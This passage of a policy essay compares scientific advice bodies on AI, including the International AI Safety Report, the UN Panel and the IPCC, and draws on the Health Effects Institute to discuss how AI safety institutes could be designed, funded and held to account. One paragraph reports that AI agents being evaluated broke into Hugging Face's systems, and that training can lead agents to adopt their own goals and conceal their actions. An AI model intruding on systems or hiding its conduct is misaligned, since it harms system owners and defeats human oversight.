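The US gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. The US may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international agreements in general, as it had just left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The second explanation better fits its conduct at the UN later that month, when its representative objected to the idea of the UN Panel before the Panel had written anything.

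The refusal did the Report little practical harm. It came out on time, and American academics and companies still took part. In his only stated regret, Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The larger harm will probably come later, because officials in the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, can now dismiss the findings without contradicting a document their government signed.

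In Guston's theory, a boundary organization should suffer when a principal withdraws support. The Report barely suffered when the US government withdrew its support, which suggests that it had only ever been weakly accountable to that government. This weak accountability also let it survive the withdrawal.

### What approval buys the climate panel

Governments have much more power over the IPCC. They help define its questions, nominate experts and comment on drafts. Scientists assess the research and write the full report, but representatives of 195 member states must then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In the most recent completed assessment, nearly 800 experts reviewed more than 66,000 articles and received 200,000 comments on their drafts.

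A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. Pouget and colleagues add that approval helps findings go directly into national and international policy, and that officials build useful relationships while negotiating. One IPCC expert interviewed for *Science for transformative change* placed the agreement of so many countries "somewhere on the spectrum from remarkable to miraculous".

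One drawback is that an assessment typically takes five to seven years. In the year between the Report's two editions, AI agents went from reliably completing coding tasks that take a programmer under 10 minutes to reliably completing ones that take about half an hour. A summary that took six years to approve would describe systems that were no longer in use.

Approval can also make a report less frank. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise, and the risk is greatest where the evidence is uncertain, as it often is with AI. Approving a text also does not commit anyone to act on it. The IPCC has had limited influence on the policies countries adopt under the Paris Agreement, and emissions have continued to rise.

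Even so, the IPCC fits Guston's third criterion much better than the Report does. Governments can reject the summary, and scientists can refuse to do the work it depends on.

### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the UN's *FAQ*. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report on non-military AI, as well as shorter briefs when they think these are necessary. The UN does not review or approve their findings.

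According to the UN record, 117 countries voted for the appointment and two, the US and Paraguay, voted against. The American representative called the UN Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it thought a Russian nominee who managed a state-owned bank might have a conflict of interest. The UK voted in favor but urged the members to agree on rules for handling evidence and disagreement, and to publish them.

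The IPCC's plenary, an assembly of all its member states, sets rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and how to approve a report. The UN Panel has no such assembly, and its founding resolution left these procedures open because governments could not agree on them.

Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a panel loses scientific credibility if governments control it too closely, but produces findings they cannot use if it ignores them. The UN Panel has to avoid both problems while producing a report every year, with members who meet mostly online and most of whom have little experience of the UN.

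Oweke, who previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some link to the UN Panel so they could guide its administration. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. Governments also wanted to protect the panel from UN agencies that compete for money and mandates, and did not want the UN's digital technology office, which now coordinates the panel, to run its secretariat.

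Oweke's solution is for the UN Panel to make its procedural decisions openly, show that it is independent, represent diverse views, and select and review evidence rigorously. This is sensible, but Guston would ask what happens if the members don't do it. Openness lets governments and scientists see what the UN Panel is doing, but accountability also requires that they be able to act on what they see. The General Assembly can replace the members in 2029 or let the UN Panel lapse. Until then, the members answer to politicians mainly by presenting their work to them. Scientists can criticize the reports but have no formal role in reappointing members.

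### How governments received the first report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on July 1, 2026, four months after the panel first met and just before UN member states gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report's central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

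Governments were polite about the report but committed to little. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the EU stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The US took part at working level, and its speaker emphasized adoption and economic growth. Some participants at a later policy discussion thought the report had helped the UN to talk about safety and security as well as capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use AI). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) links the report, which described AI governance as fragmented and largely voluntary, to a proposal at Geneva to connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator.

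Governments might have preferred a different emphasis. In consultations before Geneva, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. China had already asked the UN Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The report did discuss unequal access to AI, but in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that it emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk without explaining why. They observe that these priorities resemble the research interests of some prominent panel members.

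That may be a sign of healthy independence from governments, but outsiders cannot easily tell. The UN requires members to disclose their interests, yet Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report. It listed its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. Members were also supposed to document scientific disagreement, but the report included only the statement that "no member endorses every point". Tucker and colleagues say none of this is evidence of capture. They are not hostile to the project, since one of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the UN Panel.

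The UN Panel's first brief shows the advantage of working without government approval. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel published its assessment on September 21, while world leaders were gathering in New York. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

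Governments would probably have taken far longer to agree on those sentences. But the UN Panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that its briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The Panel was fast partly because it postponed or relaxed the checks that both principals might want.

### Two reports, or one twice

Pouget and colleagues had proposed a different arrangement in 2024, after a July workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They argued that no single process could be fast, rigorous, broad and politically accepted at once, so they recommended two separate reports. The UN would work closely with governments, as the IPCC does, on a broad report that might take several years. Independent scientists would write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, and policymakers would do little more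 than endorse its list of questions.

Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts for the independent report. The network of AI safety institutes had technical knowledge but few members. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had experience with annual expert reports but would struggle to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a nongovernmental federation of scientific bodies, was more independent but had less secure funding. They rated the network's resistance to political disputes as "strong", which looks too high now that the US has withdrawn from commitments to joint testing.

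In Guston's terms, only the UN half of this plan would be a full boundary organization. The independent report would be accountable mainly to science, and the two would be linked by formal agreements, joint events and shared experts. The plan therefore allows for the possibility that one organization may be unable to serve both science and politics well.

The UN instead set up an annual report by independent experts, which Pouget and colleagues had warned could dilute attention to AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that the UN's universal membership can confer. There are now two scientist-led reports with the same person at or near the top of each, and governments approve neither. The work is divided between them mostly by subject. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition of the Report to risks at the frontier of AI, dropping topics such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly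 to complement the UN Panel's work.

An Oxford plan, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, offers a compromise between approval and consultation. An advisory council would review the annual report and could add dissenting footnotes. If governments sat on the council, they could object publicly but not delete findings. A government that disliked one chapter could then record its objection instead of rejecting the whole report, and readers would learn what it disliked, which they never did with the American refusal.

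### A conference as the scientific principal

Writing before the UN Panel existed, Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a member of the Report's writing group, argued that the scientific side lacked an institution to form a consensus for AI policy. The Report synthesizes evidence well, but Bommasani treats that as a separate task. Bommasani proposes that researchers form that consensus at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. They would follow the IPCC's example by deliberating at length instead of voting, using standard terms for degrees of uncertainty and publishing dissent.

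The proposal does not describe a boundary organization, because no government would commission the work or be able to reject it. Bommasani also tests legitimacy more narrowly than Cash and colleagues do, checking whether the participants are experts and whether scientists can easily take part, but not whether the process seems fair to everyone the advice affects.

NeurIPS might be more useful as a principal. Scientists have little organized power over AISI, the Report or the UN Panel. A conference that could state an agreed position, or show exactly where its members disagreed, would give governments something to check these bodies against. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money and that many company employees attend. The conference would therefore need strong rules on conflicts of interest before anyone could treat its position as that of science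 alone.

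## What the theory implies for the design of AI safety institutes

Guston's theory describes organizations that already exist, but it also suggests how to build one:

1. Governments act on technical advice only if both politicians and scientists trust it.
2. Politicians and scientists each trust a body that they can hold to account.
3. An AI safety institute should therefore answer separately to government and to science.

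AI safety institutes are too new and too few for anyone to compare their designs, so most of the evidence comes from farming, forestry and air pollution.

### Must both sides trust the advice?

Governments sometimes act on advice before scientists can judge it. The British cyber defense agency warned the public about the Astra models without waiting for outside researchers to repeat AISI's test.

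Clark and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the claim. They studied a program on tropical forests at CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centers, and sorted its work by how people wanted to use the knowledge. Researchers who only wanted to understand something needed the results to be credible. A farmer or minister making a decision also needed them to be relevant. When several parties were bargaining, the advice also had to seem fair to all of them, because each suspected the others of using science for their own ends.

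On this view, if AISI's work is competent and timely, it can help a minister decide whether to strengthen government networks. AISI needs much wider trust for its results to support a treaty, or a law that companies and civil society groups are fighting over.

### Does accountability produce trust?

The workshop report by Guston and colleagues includes a study by David Cash of the High Plains aquifer, which lies under parts of eight US states. Farmers there were pumping out water faster than rain replaced it. Cash interviewed more than 80 scientists, officials, farmers and extension agents (who bring university research to farmers). He also surveyed 220 county extension agents and drew on data from nine counties in Nebraska, Kansas and Texas.

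A county agent answers to both the state agricultural college, which employs the agent, and an elected county committee, which helps set the agent's priorities and can recommend hiring or firing. Cash found that agents took farmers' questions to researchers and turned general findings into advice for particular fields. Farmers and scientists also jointly built models of crops, water and costs. Neither group alone could have produced a model that was both relevant and scientifically sound. Cash concluded that information systems with the features of a boundary organization lead to more effective management.

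This was an observational study, so Cash could not give some counties an accountable agent and leave others without one. The workshop report mostly shows who talked to whom and who built the models, not whether accountability slowed the loss of water. Trust may also have come first, since the extension service dates from 1914.

Farm advice is also an easier case than AI. Farmers can often see by the next harvest whether the advice was good, and no company can stop a hydrologist from measuring an aquifer. An AI safety institute warns about disasters that may never happen, and companies can withhold the models it needs to test. Cash's study makes it plausible that answering to two sides helps when both want the advice, but it is weak evidence about AI.

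Accountability to one side can also make it harder to serve the other. The workshop report describes Sea Grant, a US program that does for coasts roughly what extension does for farms. Its Hawaii branch taught teachers about climate change until the national office changed the education agenda and the branch had to stop. Susanne Moser, who studied the program, suggested that answering to Congress and the national office might limit how well it could work as a boundary organization.

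The CGIAR study fits the theory less well. In Sumberjaya, in upland Sumatra, the authorities had sent police to evict coffee farmers from protected forests. Researchers from the program found that coffee farms and mixed-use trees could provide an income and still protect the watershed. This helped farmers and officials agree on permits that gave farmers conditional rights to the land. No Indonesian institution had the trust of everyone involved, so nobody could formally hold the researchers to account. They dealt with each group separately and relied heavily on the reputations of a few individuals.

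Clark and colleagues found virtually no formal accountability in such highly political cases. The formal arrangements that did exist were with donors, and they tended to protect the donors' interests rather than those of local people. But the same program contributed to the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a global study the UN launched in 2001, and in that work it answered to two separate boards. Conservation and development groups both accepted the result.

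The CGIAR evidence has its own weaknesses. It rests on 74 interviews and a consultation with 42 of the program's own researchers, and several of the co-authors worked for a center that took part. It also covers a single prize-winning program, which leaves few failures for comparison.

Accountability is therefore one way to earn trust, but not the only one. Unlike personal reputation, it remains when people leave. Clark and colleagues recognized the risk of relying on individuals when they asked whether the work in Sumberjaya would outlast its staff. This risk matters for an AI safety institute, whose best-known experts could easily find jobs at AI companies.

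### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is probably the closest precedent for an AI safety institute, because it studies the products of an industry that helps pay for it. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the carmakers were fighting over emissions standards. Congress had told the carmakers to prove that their products did not threaten public health, but the EPA did not trust their research. Charles Powers, then an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded both sides to pay for an independent institute.

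According to Guston and colleagues, each side contributed about $3 million a year. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, chaired the first board. The sponsors approve the board's members, who then act independently and appoint two committees. The research committee asks the sponsors what they need to know, chooses scientists to find out and oversees their work. The review committee criticizes the finished study, and the Health Effects Institute (HEI) publishes the criticism alongside it. HEI says in a presentation that it does not advocate policies.

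HEI's sponsors are a regulator and the industry it regulates, rather than politicians and scientists. Scientists hold HEI to account mainly through its review committee and outside reviews. This departs from Guston's model, but it makes HEI more relevant to AI, where institutes also have to deal with companies.

In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found that HEI's research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. It recommended a strategic plan, closer relations with the sponsors and less insistence on balanced funding. HEI had earned its credibility partly by sacrificing salience, even though air pollution changes far more slowly than AI. It later brought in new sponsors and board members and studied a wider range of pollution sources.

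The Health Effects Institute (HEI) passed a harder test in 2000. Lawmakers and industry groups had questioned the reliability of two studies linking fine particles in the air to early death, which the government had used as the basis for its 1997 air standards. *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) recounts that HEI reanalyzed the data without revealing participants' private information and confirmed the original findings. Carmakers still fund HEI 25 years later, and AISI does not yet have that kind of evidence of independence.

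The EPA still pays the Health Effects Institute (HEI) about what it did in 2000, although inflation has cut the value of that money by almost half since the workshop. HigherGov, a website that collects federal spending records, lists an EPA grant to HEI of $15 million over five years from September 2025, or $3 million a year. The grant record lists protecting jobs in the car industry among the EPA's goals, along with clean air. HEI's annual report names 19 makers of vehicles and engines as sponsors, and its *HEI Sponsors* page describes funding from the EPA and the industry as "typically" balanced.

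An AI safety institute could copy most of these features, but each would work less well:

| Health Effects Institute | Possible AI equivalent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator and industry pay similar amounts | Government and AI companies share the cost | A few companies would supply half the money and also control access to the models |
| Sponsors approve an independent board | Government and companies approve a board that includes scientists | Many AI experts have worked for the companies |
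| A research committee commissions studies | A committee decides which models and risks to test | Companies may replace a model before the committee finishes its work |
| A separate committee publishes a critique of each study | Outside scientists criticize each evaluation | Reviewers cannot repeat a test on a model they cannot use |
| HEI reanalyzes disputed studies and keeps personal data private | Approved researchers recheck results in a secure facility | The company that owns the secrets may want to hide a bad result |

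The small number of companies is the hardest of these problems to solve. If one of 19 manufacturers left HEI, the others could keep it going, but an AI safety institute that lost OpenAI would lose both money and access to some of the most capable models.

Speed is easier to manage. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gap between a leading company's model releases at about two months. An institute could publish urgent findings at once and have a separate committee criticize them afterwards. The criticism would often come too late for the model tested, but it would improve the next test.

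### Law and leadership

A statute would stop ministers from changing AISI's remit on their own. It would force politicians to argue in public about what the institute is for, and could require regular outside reviews of its science. But laws are slow to change. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, warns that government bodies that survive long enough become nearly impossible to reform. Wallsten also cites research showing that politicians have most influence over an agency when they create it, so a bad statute could preserve its drafters' mistakes for decades. A statute also doesn't guarantee a budget. The Office of Technology Assessment was created by statute and still lost its funding. A short law that set out the institute's duties and left its methods open would avoid some of these problems.

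Politicians can also control an institute through its head. A minister who can appoint and dismiss the head at will has a sanction that scientists lack. At HEI the board manages the staff, so a sponsor cannot fire the director on its own. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, have stronger protection. Kalkar and colleagues explain that separate trustees must consent before anyone ends a member's contract. A government could likewise require a scientific board's consent before dismissing the head of its institute.

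This would give scientists the formal power they now lack over AISI. However, a minister who answers to Parliament for an institute needs some way to remove a head who is failing. Scientists might also protect a colleague, especially in a field where evaluators and company staff often share friends and opinions. A weaker rule would make the minister publish reasons for a dismissal and let the scientific board reply, so the scientists could embarrass the minister but not overrule the decision.

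### Who pays

Public funding is simple and keeps an institute answerable to voters, but a government can end it in a single budget. Adding money from companies makes the institute less dependent on ministers but more dependent on the firms it examines. Kalkar and colleagues compare this danger to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked a rating.

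Their solution is a compulsory fee that companies would pay into a common fund. An independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, so a company couldn't pick a lenient tester or withhold payment after a bad result. American drug companies already pay fees that help fund the government's review of their clinical trials. This is the best case for mixed funding, but it needs legislation, and an institute funded by such fees might come to depend on the industry's growth.

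An endowment would free an institute from dependence on annual budgets and company fees. It would also remove the main sanction a government or sponsor has when the work is poor.

### Publication and access

Scientists cannot punish bad work they never see, so giving an institute the right to publish may do more to hold it accountable to scientists than giving them seats on its board. However, a full account of a successful cyberattack could help criminals, and companies may reveal less to an institute that can publish everything.

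Kalkar and colleagues propose different levels of disclosure. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would learn what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. Companies could dispute a finding but not suppress it. This is a sensible compromise, but the research bodies that check testing methods would receive only anonymous, combined results. They would need more detail to judge a disputed test.

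A legal right of access would let an institute publish an unwelcome finding about a company without losing access to its next model. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. This arrangement is still voluntary, and Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already emerged.

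Any such right would need limits to protect trade secrets. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write down their question and the evidence they need before testing starts, with a neutral arbitrator to settle disputes. Under a similar rule in the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers who request an online platform's data must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can suggest an alternative.

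The case against compulsion is that it may give evaluators less than voluntary cooperation does. A company could hand over a model without providing the engineers who know how to get the most out of it. The law also cannot make a company hand over records that nobody kept. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

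### Testing and enforcement

The EU AI Office combines jobs that Britain and the US keep apart. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their developers. The Act also creates a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Office to a dangerous model. But the Commission selects the panel and can decide not to act on its alerts.

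If one institute both evaluates and regulates, a company cannot ignore its evaluations, and the regulator does not have to rely on tests that somebody else designed for another purpose. But a company that expects a fine has good reason to send lawyers rather than engineers and to answer only the questions it must. Officials may also find it hard to admit that a test was flawed after punishing someone because of it.

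HEI shows the advantage of separating research from regulation. It studies the health effects of pollution, and the EPA decides what to do about them. Kalkar and colleagues apply the same principle to AI, treating an evaluation as evidence for regulators and courts rather than as a verdict. But an institute with no powers may produce excellent evidence that nobody acts on.

The two arrangements can be combined. A regulator could compel a company to provide a model, and a separate institute could test it and publish the result. The institute would no longer depend on the company's goodwill, and its staff would not have to defend a penalty. But companies would soon learn that whatever they told the testers could reach the regulator, so separating the two bodies would not fully restore the candor of a voluntary arrangement.

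### An endowed institute

Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, proposes a much more independent body. It would have about 14 resident scholars and spend $12 million a year from a $250 million endowment, which AI companies could provide. Donors would have no seats on the board, no veto and no way to take their money back. The institute would also be located outside political capitals, so that its scholars would spend less time among the people they study.

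Wallsten cites Guston's view that such institutions must be accountable to both science and politics, but Wallsten's design removes most of the means of holding the institute to account. Politicians could not cut its budget, and its donors could not leave. Guston expected stability to come from exposure to such pressure rather than insulation from it.

Wallsten has good reasons for wanting insulation. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although according to Wallsten it had not run out of money and was arguably the most influential research group on AI governance. The proposed institute would also need no access to secret models, because it would study how companies and governments behave rather than test what AI can do. It would therefore complement AISI more than replace it, and would depend less on anyone's cooperation.

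The weakness is that the institute could keep doing bad work. Wallsten acknowledges that the RAND Corporation, the model for the proposal, had great influence on US nuclear strategy without democratic oversight, and that its assumptions contributed to disastrous errors in Vietnam. The proposal calls for outside reviews, and says that the founders should revise or abandon the design if it has informed no decisions after five years. But nobody outside the institute could make the trustees close it, and the endowment would protect bad research as well as good.

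### Independent verification organizations

An independent verification organization is a licensed expert body, usually private, that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. In September 2026 California passed a law that lets the state approve such organizations, though companies do not have to use them. Illinois will require large developers of advanced AI to have independent audits every year from 2028.

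Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organizations that evaluate AI, want to divide the work among many bodies. Legislators would decide which risks require testing, standards bodies would define good methods, and verification organizations would run the tests. An oversight body would license the verification organizations and could revoke the license of one that did poor work.

Guston would leave the boundary to one organization's staff, whereas Kalkar and colleagues try to settle in advance who makes each kind of decision. Their approach resembles the clean division that made policy harder in Jasanoff's study, and it may be just as awkward for questions such as how much evidence of safety is enough. The system's 15 or so kinds of participants could spend a lot of time arguing about who should decide, and several of the bodies it needs do not exist yet.

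A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have CAISI license the organizations that test advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the licensing body should not also carry out evaluations, because that would create a conflict of interest. If Congress adopted both ideas, CAISI would have to give up the testing that has been its main job.
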